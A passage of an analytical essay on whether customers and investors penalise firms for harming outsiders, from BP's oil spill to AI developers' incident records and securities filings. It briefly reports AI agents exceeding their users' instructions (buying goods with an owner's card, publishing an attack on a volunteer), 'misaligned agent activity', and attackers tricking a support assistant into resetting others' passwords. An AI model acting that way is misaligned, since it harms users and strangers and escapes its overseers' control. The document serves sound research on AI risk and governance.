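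Barrage and colleagues found that prices at BP stations fell less in areas that had received more of the advertising. A simple comparison between areas could mislead, since BP might have advertised most where people already liked the brand. Barrage and colleagues therefore estimated the effect using the number of elections for mayor, governor and senator in each area during the years of BP's campaign. Political advertisements crowd out commercial ones, and the election calendar is unrelated to local opinions of BP. On this estimate, an extra $3.6 million of advertising in an area reduced the fall in price by 1.44 cents a gallon, more than the average fall of 1.1 cents.

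The advertising had no detectable effect on fleet-card sales, but it may have helped BP keep its dealers. Where BP had advertised least, its share of petrol stations fell by about 6 percent after the spill, from around 11 percent of all stations to a little over 10. Where it had advertised more, the share didn't detectably fall. Dealers are themselves counterparties, and some apparently changed brands because their customers were leaving. Barrage and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because BP and its competitors may also have changed their marketing after the spill.

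If the advertising protected BP because customers thought the blowout was bad luck, the protection was undeserved, because an official commission traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP and its contractors. A firm that can win this kind of forgiveness with advertisements has less reason to spend money on safer wells.

### Exxon's cut-up credit cards

After the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, campaigners told drivers to cut up their Exxon credit cards and mail them back, and legislators in several states called for a boycott. About 10,000 of 7 million cards came back, or about one in 700, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10,000 Angry Credit Card Holders Deluge Exxon With Plastic*.

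Nobody seems to have studied Exxon's sales station by station, as Barrage and colleagues did for BP. Exxon acknowledged some "localized effects" on business but, according to The Battalion (1989), said no dealer had reported a drop in the volume of petrol sold. Exxon had an interest in making the boycott look weak, and it made the statement on the day of the national protest, too early for good figures. A Massachusetts association of petrol retailers surveyed its dealers that day and couldn't yet judge the effect.

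Sales volume also leaves out price. The owner of an Exxon station in Los Angeles told the newspaper that he was offering lower prices to keep his customers. If many dealers did the same, they could have sold as much petrol as before and still lost money. That loss would be hard to detect without price data like those available for BP.

Trilby Lundberg, who published a survey of the petrol market, later said that the boycott of BP "did not catch fire", though it had hurt all the retailers a little. CSP Daily News' *BP Dodging Boycott*, which carried her comments, notes that the anger took 40 days to produce a one-day national boycott.

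Exxon's company-wide accounts are little help in judging whether customers left after the 1989 spill. Revenue rose from $96.29 billion in 1989 to $117.08 billion in 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exxon, Chevron Profits Surge; Gulf Crisis Cited*, but oil prices had jumped after Iraq invaded Kuwait. A loss of a few percent at American petrol stations would be hard to detect in a change of that size. Exxon's charge for the spill, $1.68 billion in 1989 alone, is much easier to see in them.

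Even the drivers who joined the Exxon boycott may not have acted only out of concern for Alaskans. Petrol prices had risen by an average of 10 percent since the spill, and by as much as 25 percent in the Pacific Northwest. The groups calling for the boycott were protesting about those prices as well as the clean-up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Consumer Groups Urge Boycott of Exxon Gasoline*.

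### Volkswagen: cheated buyers or dirty air?

Volkswagen harmed its customers and outsiders with the same act. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Customers who had paid for clean diesel cars got polluting ones, and people who lived near busy roads breathed the exhaust.

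Used-car prices give some idea of which harm mattered to buyers. Volkswagen earns nothing when one driver sells an old diesel to another, so a buyer who only wants to punish the company has little reason to avoid the car. Strittmatter and Lechner (2020), in *Sorting in the Used-Car Market After the Volkswagen Emission Scandal*, studied advertisements on an online car market and found that after the scandal, more used Volkswagen diesels came up for sale and asking prices fell for the cars most likely to contain the software.

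Buyers were therefore reacting, at least in part, to the cars themselves. Some may have feared that a repair would reduce the engine's power or fuel economy, or that the car would be hard to resell. Others may have disliked driving a car that harmed their neighbours, which is the only one of these motives that concerns outsiders. Prices alone can't separate the motives.

Sales of new cars suggest more clearly that buyers were reacting to the deception. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues found in *Firms and Collective Reputation* that the scandal reduced American sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart cars. They attribute the fall mainly to damage to German carmakers' shared reputation, and partly to a move away from diesels. Drivers angry at Volkswagen for polluting the air had no reason to punish BMW, and might even have bought a BMW instead, but drivers who no longer believed what German carmakers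 said about their engineering would have avoided both.

Volkswagen probably lost more sales because it deceived customers than because its cars polluted. Drivers buy large, high-emission cars when the manufacturer is honest about the emissions. But no study has separated the effects of the two harms on sales, and some buyers must have cared about both.

### When boycotts hurt

Boycotts can take away far more business than BP lost. In 1995, Greenpeace opposed Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, an obsolete oil storage tank, in the Atlantic. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by 40 percent at one point, according to LSE USAPP's *Boycotts are more likely to be effective* (2018), and Shell abandoned the plan. Because 40 percent was the peak decline, it should be compared with BP's worst month, when fleet-card sales were down 7.5 percent.

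Surprisingly, Shell lost more customers over a plan to sink one storage tank than BP lost over the largest accidental marine oil spill in history. One possible reason is that Shell could meet German drivers' demand at once by dropping its plan, whereas BP was already trying to stop its leak and a boycott could not have made it stop sooner. This explanation is consistent with both cases, but two cases are too few to test it.

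Buyers will also act on causes unrelated to a product's quality. Many Americans stopped buying French wine in 2003 because France opposed the invasion of Iraq. Chavis and Leslie measured the effect with checkout data from shops in Boston, Los Angeles, Houston and San Diego. They estimated that French producers may have lost $112 million in American sales (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2010). They extrapolated this figure from those four cities, where people drink a lot of wine. Leslie criticised earlier research on boycotts for looking only at share prices.

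Many boycotts fail to make their targets give in, although they can still reduce a company's sales and damage its reputation, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The experts it consulted during the BP spill expected the boycott to be only a nuisance compared with BP's legal liability, and the sales data support that prediction.

### Which conditions matter?

The best evidence outside the laboratory is for vividness. Drivers began to boycott BP after the spill passed a certain severity, and the boycott grew with the amount leaked each day and the number of news reports. But this evidence comes from a single disaster, and it is unclear whether the leak and the coverage affected drivers separately or drivers judged the size of the leak from the coverage.

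It probably also matters whether customers believe the firm was to blame. The advertising results fit this idea, but Barrage and colleagues did not measure what drivers thought had caused the spill. Drivers may instead have felt attached to a brand they had seen often. However, BP's corporate advertising protected it more in areas with more hybrid cars and more members of environmental groups, while advertising for individual stations and their shops showed no such pattern, which counts against this explanation.

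Buyers also have to know whose product they are buying. In the western United States, BP sold most of its petrol under the ARCO name, with "A part of BP" in small letters at the bottom of the sign. Fewer drivers would presumably boycott a station like that, but neither of the main studies tested this. The same problem could weaken a campaign against an AI company whose model runs inside another firm's software.

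The idea that customers leave only if they have a close substitute is mostly conjecture. Petrol and wine have plenty of substitutes, so these cases can't show what customers would have done without them. The power companies in Jones and Rubin's study suffered no clear loss, and their customers couldn't switch, but the oil firms suffered no clear loss either. A proper test would compare the effects of the same harmful event in places where customers could and couldn't switch.

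There is stronger evidence that the cost of switching matters, at least in the laboratory, where buyers gave up the harmless product more often as its price rose. In real markets the evidence is indirect. Even in the worst month after the spill, BP stations had to cut prices by no more than 2.9 cents a gallon on average, which saves a driver 35 cents on a 12-gallon tank. A motorist in Kentucky told reporters that the spill was "absolutely horrible" but that he would still buy wherever petrol was cheapest, "even if it's only two pennies cheaper".

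## Do the dangers of AI fall mainly on people outside the developer's markets?

The gravest dangers probably do, but many everyday harms fall on people who use AI, and nobody has good figures for the proportions. The question matters because of a simple argument about what markets will punish. It has two premises:

1. Reputational penalties come from counterparties protecting their own interests.
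2. The gravest risks of AI fall mostly on people who have no dealings with the developer.

It seems to follow that the market will penalise AI developers for those risks by much less than the harm they threaten. The research on fraud, pollution and boycotts mostly supports the premise about counterparties, although some drivers avoided BP for other people's sake. The premise about AI's victims needs separate evidence. Even if it is true, the conclusion may not follow, because customers can have selfish reasons to leave a developer that has harmed a stranger.

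### An early version of the argument

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out much of this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), three years before ChatGPT came out. All three gave OpenAI as their affiliation. They accepted that the risk of losing customers gives AI companies, like other firms, a reason to make their products safe, but thought this incentive was weaker in AI.

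One reason was that buyers can't inspect a complex AI model, just as airline passengers can't inspect aviation software. They could wait to see which systems fail, but some failures might be irreversible. Another was that AI can harm people other than the buyer. A biased tool for assessing defendants before trial is more likely to harm the defendants than the court that bought it. Other harms, such as a loss of trust in online sources, spread so widely that it is hard to hold any one company responsible.

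Competition could weaken the incentive further. If being first to market is worth a lot, a company that spends time on safety falls behind its rivals, so each company has a reason to cut its safety work to keep up.

Askell and colleagues treated companies as purely profit-seeking only to explore a bad case, and did not find this assumption plausible. They noted that employees of technology companies had shown concern for the social effects of their work. A developer may have to pay its staff more to stay if they consider it reckless.

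### Sorting the harms by victim

A developer's direct customers are the people who pay for its products and the businesses that build on its models. Those businesses have customers of their own, who deal with the developer only indirectly. Many other people have no dealings with it.

| Harm | Who suffers first | Who else may suffer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | Users, including the customers of businesses that build on the model | Those businesses, and people the model defames |
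| Harm to vulnerable users | Children and people in distress who use the product | Their families, and anyone they attack |
| Leaked customer data | Users and business customers | Other people named in the data |
| Fraud | The targets of the scam | People and companies the scammer impersonates |
| Intrusions into strangers' systems | The owners of the systems | People whose records the systems hold |
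| Weapons misuse | The public | Users, as members of the public |
| Loss of control over an AI system | Possibly everyone | The developer itself |

The harms in the upper rows mostly affect people who can take their business elsewhere. The bottom two rows contain the largest possible disasters, and most of their victims would be people outside the developer's markets. This supports the premise about AI's victims, but the severity ranking relies on forecasts of what AI could do, because neither kind of catastrophe has happened yet.

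Harm to a business's own customers can still affect the developer through the business. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents to find failures of chatbots and similar products that had hurt the businesses running them. Damage to reputation was the main harm in almost 90 percent of the cases it identified, and financial loss was the main harm in only two cases. Much of the damage to reputation was bad publicity, which may not have reduced the business's sales. In 69 percent of cases the business changed nothing, but in 12 percent it shut the product down, and a business that does that may also stop paying for the model. The developer loses money this way only if the business blames the model rather than its own set-up.

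The theory fits vulnerable users less well. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, including cases of misuse. Children who use a chatbot are often not the ones paying for it, so any penalty depends on their parents finding out about the harm and cancelling.

When AI is used for fraud, the criminal may be one of the developer's paying customers. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, note that in most recorded cases of AI fraud and manipulation, a user or third party had misused the system. The victims bear the loss, which rarely reaches the AI company, partly because the law largely shields online platforms from liability for what others post.

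The victims of intrusions are harder to classify as customers or outsiders. By September 26, 2026, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, such as running code or using websites. Some of those organisations may well be OpenAI customers, even if they had no part in the agent's task.

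### Who suffers in recorded incidents

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 publicly reported incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. Most incidents harmed people who had not deliberately used the system, such as a person whose face appears in a deepfake.

The most common category was harm to autonomy, which included impersonation. In all but one case, it fell on people or organisations other than the user. Political and economic harms affected society at large, again with one exception.

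The causes of harm also differed between users and non-users. Someone used AI maliciously in 198 of the incidents, or about 40 percent. Malicious, undisclosed or unwelcome uses were the usual source of harm to non-users. Users were most often harmed when the model stated something false as fact.

Li and colleagues conclude that people who choose to use generative AI take on little of its risk, while those harmed often have to rely on slow and indirect remedies such as lawsuits. They think developers therefore rarely have an incentive to prevent this kind of harm, and that outside bodies will probably have to supply one. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that harms to society at large, such as disinformation, seldom fall on identifiable people and so rarely give anyone a claim against the company.

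Other counts differ. Velázquez and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, studied 639 incidents and found that the vast majority harmed the person using the system. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found a more even split among 962 incidents. Members of the public going about ordinary life, such as walking down a street, were harmed in 39 percent of them, users in 35 percent and vulnerable people in 34 percent. One incident can count toward several of these groups. Where a large technology company had both built and run the system, users were harmed in 76 percent of cases, many of them Tesla crashes or problems with social media feeds.

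Both of those studies covered AI of every kind. Li and colleagues think this explains why their result differs from that of Velázquez and colleagues, since older kinds of AI don't produce deepfakes. It is probably a large part of the explanation, but the method may matter too. Velázquez and colleagues had language models sort the incidents, while Li and colleagues sorted them by hand. When an incident caused more than two types of harm, Li and colleagues kept the two most severe. They judged severity partly by the size of the group harmed, so harms to society were more likely to be kept than harms to a single user.

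Someone harmed by an AI system they were not using may still be a customer of the company that made it. For example, a firm that loses money to a scam using a cloned voice might subscribe to the same voice generator to make its advertisements.

### Why the records can't settle the proportions

All these counts rely on databases that editors and volunteers compile mainly from press reports, so the totals depend on what journalists cover and what editors look for. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including 27 scams and 25 political influence operations. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that some of these came from a deliberate search for older cases from Kosovo. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 influence operations concern Kosovo. Without them, influence operations would make up 8 percent of the batch instead of 17 percent. Nearly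 all the victims of such operations are outsiders, so one editor's research project can noticeably change the share of incidents that harm outsiders.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, show the same problem in a set of 487 events involving AI agents and related systems. Of these events, 38 percent did real harm. Only five of the 285 events that came from researchers' demonstrations and reports of security flaws were harmful, compared with 179 of the other 202. If researchers had published twice as many demonstrations and reports with similar results, the harmful share would have dropped to 24 percent without any agent becoming safer.

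The databases also miss many incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two leading databases' incidents with "agent" in the title. One had 20 and the other 16, but only six appeared in both. The companies' own records may be far larger. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models, according to an Axios report quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Many of those episodes may have harmed nobody.

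It isn't clear whether the records understate harm to users or to outsiders more. A newspaper is more likely to report a fake video of a politician than bad tax advice given to a subscriber. If one in a thousand of a billion users lost money each year because of a wrong answer, that would be a million people, and hardly any would appear in a database. On the other hand, the victim of a telephone scam may never learn that the voice was synthetic. Harms that build up slowly, such as a decline in critical thinking, have no single event for anyone to report.

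Even a complete count of past incidents would be little help in judging the gravest risks. An incident database counts a chatbot's embarrassing reply and a fraud campaign with thousands of victims as one entry each. It has no entries for catastrophes that have not happened, although these matter most to the argument.

### When a stranger's loss warns the customer

An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer system might do the same to its owner's, so even customers who don't care about the stranger have a reason to leave. The idea that misconduct reveals something about a firm applies more directly here than to the plating company, because the same AI model can break into the stranger's system and do the customer's work.

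The incidents that Wang and colleagues collected support this objection. Of 695 incidents, 261 involved a system going beyond what its user had asked for. One agent, asked to look for cheap eggs, bought some with its owner's card. Another published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. Only the first case harmed the agent's own user, but a business deciding whether to give an agent access to its files and accounts should worry about both.

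How much a customer learns also depends on how the owner set up the agent. Wang and colleagues found that the same model could fail differently depending on how much it did between human checks. A bank that reads about an intrusion may decide its own tighter controls would have prevented it, and keep the contract. If every developer's agents sometimes misbehave, an intrusion also gives the bank little reason to prefer a competitor.

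The objection hardly applies to deliberate misuse, which was the biggest source of harm to outsiders in Li and colleagues' data. A model that helps a fraudster write convincing messages is doing what its user wants, so honest customers have no new reason to worry about how it will handle their ordinary work. Some customers may prefer a developer with looser safeguards, because strict ones sometimes block legitimate requests. A developer that spends more on preventing misuse could therefore lose business.

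Customers can react only if they know whose system caused the harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a badly configured agent that floods another company's service with millions of requests an hour. That company can see the traffic but can't tell whose account is behind it. In Richards and colleagues' data, both the developer and the organisation running the system were unknown in 9.4 percent of incidents, and four-fifths of those incidents involved deepfakes.

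### A billion users with a small stake each

More than a billion people, about one in eight worldwide, now use AI. Unlike the fishermen downstream of the plating company, many of the people an AI disaster could hurt use the industry's products. Askell and colleagues wrote in a footnote that a company would not treat a widespread failure as an externality if it harmed the company or its consumers, though the company might still give the harm too little weight.

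Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would probably fall on people outside the developer's markets, because the risk is shared so widely that each user bears only a tiny part of it. Suppose a developer could spend $200 million on a safeguard that lowers the chance of an $8 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000. On average, the safeguard is worth $800 million to the world, or 10 cents to each of 8 billion people. A billion users would together gain $100 million, so the safeguard would not be worth its cost to them even if they all used this developer's products and could negotiate as a group.

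Real users can't negotiate as a group, so they face the same collective action problem that weakens boycotts. Many AI users also pay nothing, so the developer loses little when one of them leaves.

Large business customers could exert more pressure. But a hospital group that runs agents on its patient records will mainly want to protect its own patients and systems, so it may demand better safeguards against leaks while ignoring the risk that someone else uses the model to build a weapon.

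### A penalty that arrives too late

A large enough catastrophe would hurt customers, lenders and investors directly, giving them strong reason to abandon the developer. Fear of losing them might deter it from taking the risk, but a company can't lose more than it is worth. If the developer in the example is worth $1 trillion, it can lose at most an eighth of what the catastrophe costs. Lowering the chance of catastrophe by one in 10,000 is therefore worth no more than $100 million to its owners, and they too would refuse to pay $200 million for the safeguard. Askell and colleagues similarly warned that companies may give extreme risks too little weight if their losses can't exceed what they are able to pay.

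Customers could leave after a small failure because they fear a larger one, and investors could mark down the shares for the same reason. That would penalise the developer while it still had time to improve, but only if people heard about the small failures soon enough. OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October 2026, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

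Customers may also have few small failures to learn from. Askell and colleagues thought market forces might do little to encourage safety if AI abilities improved in sudden leaps. A system far more capable than its predecessors could cause a disaster before customers had seen how it behaves.

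## Do harms to outsiders show up in AI companies' filings and share prices?

Companies rarely mention harm to society at large when they warn investors about AI, and nobody seems to have measured how much market value they lose by harming outsiders. The best evidence on the warnings comes from Allmendinger and colleagues, who compared US securities filings with recorded AI incidents. Companies had disclosed the type of risk involved in 67 percent of system failures, but in only 2 percent of harms to public information, politics and the distribution of power. Research on share prices is more limited and provides little information about who was harmed.

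In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, threatening their income and press freedom. Before and after that month, Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned in its filings of the kind of harm the chatbot did, but not the kind the Turkish outlets suffered.

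### Whose losses count as material?

Companies registered with the SEC must describe their material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. Supporters of this standard, known as financial materiality, argue that companies don't need to report harm to others separately, because it eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue.

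That argument is weakest for outsiders, whose injuries become material only if customers leave on their behalf or the law makes the company pay.

US law also makes it fairly safe for a company to leave a risk out of its filings. Private investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule when a company simply omits a risk, although the SEC can still enforce the disclosure requirement. It is more dangerous for a company to call a risk hypothetical after it has already happened. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges that it had done this.

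Even so, the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025. The most common worry was reputation, which 38 percent of them mentioned in connection with AI, according to the National Law Review. These warnings show what managers and their lawyers fear, but not whether a company would lose business if its reputation were damaged.

### Matching incidents to warnings

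Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had supplied or used the AI systems involved. They sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. Two AI models did most of the sorting, and the main one agreed closely with a human on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings.

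For 1,901 incidents, they could check whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next filing. Companies disclosed the risk both times in 845 cases, only afterwards in 99, only beforehand in 7, and neither time in 950.

| Incidents | Share whose type of risk the company never disclosed |
| --- | --- |
| All 1,901 | 50% |
| System failures, including false answers and security attacks | 33% |
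| Harms to society's information, politics and distribution of power | 98% |
| Harm to individuals or organisations | 41% |
| Harm to groups of people | 53% |
| Harm to society as a whole | 78% |

Companies warned in advance of system failures more often than of harms to society, and the gap is too large to be explained by some companies listing more risks than others. When Allmendinger and colleagues randomly reassigned the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year, companies appeared to have warned of 29 percent of harms to society, compared with 1 percent in the real data. Among the thirteen companies that had both kinds of incident, the gap was 52 percentage points.

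The 2 percent figure depends on how finely one sorts the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the undisclosed share of harms to society drops from 98 to 58 percent. But under the broad categories, a warning that a chatbot may give wrong answers counts as a warning about damage to public information in general, which is a very different harm.

The matching already favored the companies, because it counted general warnings as disclosure. For example, the sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosure for the incident in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced false answers. Almost half of the valid matches in a sample relied on sentences this general.

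Companies told investors about only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 percent. In April 2026, for example, hackers began tricking Meta's AI support assistant into resetting the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts. Meta had warned in January that its AI tools might have security weaknesses. Its next filing changed the wording but added nothing about that type of risk.

### A rush of warnings after ChatGPT

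Companies now warn about most types of AI harm far more often than they used to, but hardly more often about harm to society.

| Kind of harm | Undisclosed share, earlier | Undisclosed share, recently |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All incidents | 68% (2022) | 26% (first half of 2026) |
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination and toxic content affecting groups or society | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
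| Harms to society's information, politics and distribution of power | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

Companies' own incidents seldom prompted them to start disclosing a risk. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions when a company began to disclose a type of risk, and only 6 percent came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Of the 972, 94 percent came in 2023 or later. The most likely trigger is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, perhaps together with the new laws that followed.

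The figures for discrimination fit poorly with the idea that companies disclose only harm to counterparties, because many victims of biased AI are outsiders. In 2018, a researcher found that Microsoft's software rated black basketball players' faces as showing more negative emotion than white players' faces. The players had bought nothing from Microsoft, yet the company had warned investors about biased data three months before the finding. Identifiable people can complain or sue when a system discriminates against them, whereas disinformation rarely gives any one person a legal claim. Whether victims can complain or sue may therefore explain the disclosures better than whether they are customers.

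### Why a missing warning may not mean a missing cost

Allmendinger and colleagues observed only what companies disclosed, so they can't tell whether an undisclosed incident cost the company nothing or had a cost it didn't report. They think the pattern points to little or no cost for harms to society. I find that plausible, but their data can't confirm it. Even when a company discloses a risk, the data don't show how the cost divides between legal penalties and lost business.

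Their victim groups also don't separate counterparties from outsiders. An "individual" could be a subscriber who got bad advice or a pedestrian hit by a car. The Turkish news outlets are organisations that depended on Google for readers, and some may have done business with it.

Amazon's filings had disclosed the relevant type of risk in only 8 of its 150 incidents, several of which injured its own workers. Those workers are counterparties, so the theory would predict more disclosure. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident is too small to matter to investors in such a large company. A $20 million injury payout, for example, would be 0.001 percent of the value of a $2 trillion company.

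Some disclosed risks may concern outsiders less than their labels suggest. Cyberattacks and weapons are among the best-disclosed types of risk, and the share of companies warning about them rose from almost nothing at the end of 2022 to 45 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Many of those companies probably feared that criminals would use AI to attack the companies themselves. Warnings often mention only the company's own losses. Among incidents involving unsafe or unreliable AI where the company had disclosed the risk, 64 percent of the matching warnings mentioned no harm to anyone else.

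The sample leaves out much of the harm to outsiders. Li and colleagues had found that deliberate misuse was a leading source of harm to people who were not using the system. Such misuse makes up 43 percent of all 9,001 incidents but only 8 percent of the 1,901 in the sample, partly because the records often don't identify the company whose system the culprit used.

OpenAI and Anthropic are missing too, because neither was filing annual reports with the SEC during the period. OpenAI had more recorded incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Later studies will be able to include Anthropic because of its stock market listing in November 2026.

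### The case for reporting harm to others

The alternative to financial materiality is impact materiality, which requires a company to report the harm it may do to others even if that harm never costs the company anything. Double materiality requires both kinds of reporting, so Alphabet would have to consider whether its search changes could endanger a free press as well as whether they could reduce its profits.

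Allmendinger and colleagues favour this approach because publicity can push companies to prevent harm. They cite Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), who found that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But miners are counterparties and may have been able to demand better conditions. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) provide a closer precedent. They found that AI companies reduced the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made them public.

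The main objection is that securities law exists to protect investors, and other laws can protect everyone else. But the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the authorities, not to the public, so an outsider may learn nothing from the report.

Disclosure may also achieve little unless someone acts on it. Allmendinger and colleagues mention several companies that made changes after AI incidents, such as the robotaxi company Cruise, which recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Each company was responding to regulators, courts or the press rather than to anything in its own filings.

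Europe already requires some companies to report on both kinds of materiality. The standards cover ten topics, none specifically about AI. Nahrstedt (2026) found that in the first two years of reports, companies were less likely to judge harm to affected communities material than harm to workers or consumers. Companies decide for themselves what is important enough to report, so a broader standard might still leave harm to outsiders underreported.

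Under a more modest proposal, companies would still report only what matters to investors. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC specify which AI incidents are material, including systematic model failures and major service outages, in a rule modeled on its 2023 rule for cybersecurity incidents. This should produce more detailed reports than "AI algorithms may be flawed", but it would not by itself make companies report harm that costs investors nothing.

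### Share prices after AI incidents

According to Allmendinger and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence: Problems and bias* (Jiang, Neyland and colleagues, 2026) found that share prices fall less after an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. This may be because investors had already allowed for the incident. Suppose it would cost a company $1 billion. If investors had thought it 10 percent likely, the share price already reflected $100 million of the loss, and the news removes the other $900 million. If a warning had led them to think it 30 percent likely, the news removes only $700 million, even though the incident costs the company the same amount.

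Disclosed incidents may also differ in other ways. They are often system failures at very large companies, where one incident hardly affects the share price. Either way, the result is about whether investors had a warning, so we can't use it to determine whether they cared who the victim was.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger loss, an average abnormal return of −21.04 percent for AI incidents at five US banks and financial companies. That is close to the 25 percent that shares lost, on average, when news of false accounts first came out.

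With five companies, one company's collapse can produce an average like that. If four lost 2 percent each and the fifth lost 97 percent, the average loss would be 21 percent. The companies with AI incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower operating cash flows than those without. The incidents may have caused those problems, but struggling companies may also be more likely to have incidents, or their shares may have been falling for other reasons. Durongkadej and colleagues also report a three-day loss of 0.13 percent across the financial industry, which ordinary price movements could easily produce.

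Research on cybersecurity gives reason to be careful with small samples of AI incidents. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Marechal, Celeny and colleagues found no significant abnormal returns across the market after incidents between 2012 and 2022, although earlier researchers had found losses. They corrected for two problems. Share prices often become more volatile around an incident, so a large movement is weaker evidence than on an ordinary day. Several companies' shares may also move together for a common reason, so 40 incidents can contain less information than 40 independent ones.

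If a share's unexplained daily movement doubles from 2 to 4 percent around the news, the average loss across 40 cases must be about 2.1 percent, rather than 1.1 percent, to be distinguishable from chance.

### Do investors demand a higher return for AI risk?

Investors may pay less for companies that seem likely to have an AI disaster, even before anything goes wrong. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, looked for this effect around the release of ChatGPT. They ranked US companies by their ESG ratings from before the release. From the day before the release to ten trading days after it, the worst-rated fifth had an average abnormal return of −2.9 percent, while the best-rated fifth gained about 1 percent.

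Their model explains why the ratings might matter more at companies that use AI heavily:

chance of a disaster = p₀ + η × z × (1 − s)²

Here z is how much AI a company uses and s is how well it manages social risks, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The basic risk, p₀, applies to every company, and η sets how much danger AI adds. If p₀ is 1 percent and η is 8 percent, a company that uses AI fully (z = 1) has a 5.5 percent chance of disaster with poor management (s = 0.25) and a 1.5 percent chance with good management (s = 0.75). For a company that uses a quarter as much AI, the chances are about 2.1 and 1.1 percent.

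The data fit this pattern. The ratings mattered most for companies with high exposure to AI, and their privacy and data security scores showed the strongest link. Options that pay out if a share price collapses also became relatively more expensive for companies with poor social ratings. Changes in analysts' profit forecasts did not differ between high-rated and low-rated companies, so Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors demanded a higher return for the risk of a disaster.

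They also found that, among companies with high AI exposure, holding shares in low-rated companies and betting against high-rated ones returned about 55 percent over 2023 and 2024. They interpret this return as compensation for risk, but it looks far too large for that. If investors required 8 percent a year from a company with steady profits, a 4 percent fall in its share price would raise the return to only about 8.3 percent. Most of the 55 percent must have come from something else, such as unexpectedly good news for the low-rated companies.

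Ceccarelli and Wang excluded technology companies, so their results are weak evidence about AI developers. Privacy and data security also mostly concern a company's own customers and employees. If investors did mark down badly managed companies, they may have been worried about harm to these counterparties rather than to outsiders.

In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 to build daily measures of news about four kinds of AI risk: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious misuse, and social, economic and environmental harm. Shen then estimated how strongly each share's price moved with unexpected changes in each measure, and tested whether the more sensitive shares earned higher returns.

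Only news about misinformation had a reliable effect. Shares that rose most when this news increased earned about 0.5 percent more a month than those at the other end of the range, after adjusting for other known influences on returns. This may not show that investors care about harm to society, because the measure of misinformation news peaked mainly when newspapers covered AI policy, such as the EU's AI Act and American executive orders. Shen interprets the extra return as compensation for uncertainty about policy, not for the damage that misinformation does.

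The lack of a clear result for misuse doesn't mean that incidents of misuse are free. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies has little to fear from one company's incident, and so has no reason to demand a higher return for that risk. The company's share price could still fall by the full cost of the incident on the day the news came out. (Ceccarelli and Wang's model departs from this standard view by assuming that investors do want extra pay for disasters at individual companies.)

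### How to compare the victims

No study appears to have both sorted AI incidents by whether the victims dealt with the company and subtracted legal costs from the fall in its value. Allmendinger and colleagues list linking incidents to fines, lawsuits and share prices as future work. Their data would be a good starting point, but someone would have to reclassify the victims as counterparties, outsiders or both before looking at share prices.

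Customers can learn from an outsider's injury that they are also at risk. The study would therefore have to record whether each incident revealed a risk to customers, as well as who the victim was.

| Incident | Loss beyond legal costs if customers care only about themselves | If they also care about strangers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver-assistance software kills the car's owner | Yes | Yes |
| The same software fault kills a pedestrian | Yes, because an owner could be next | Yes |
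| A fraudster uses a company's AI to cheat strangers | None | Yes |

The fraud cases are the most informative. If a company's value fell by more than the combined total of its legal costs, the cost of new safeguards and the income lost from the fraudsters' accounts, that would be evidence that customers care about strangers, or at least that they draw conclusions about the company's character.

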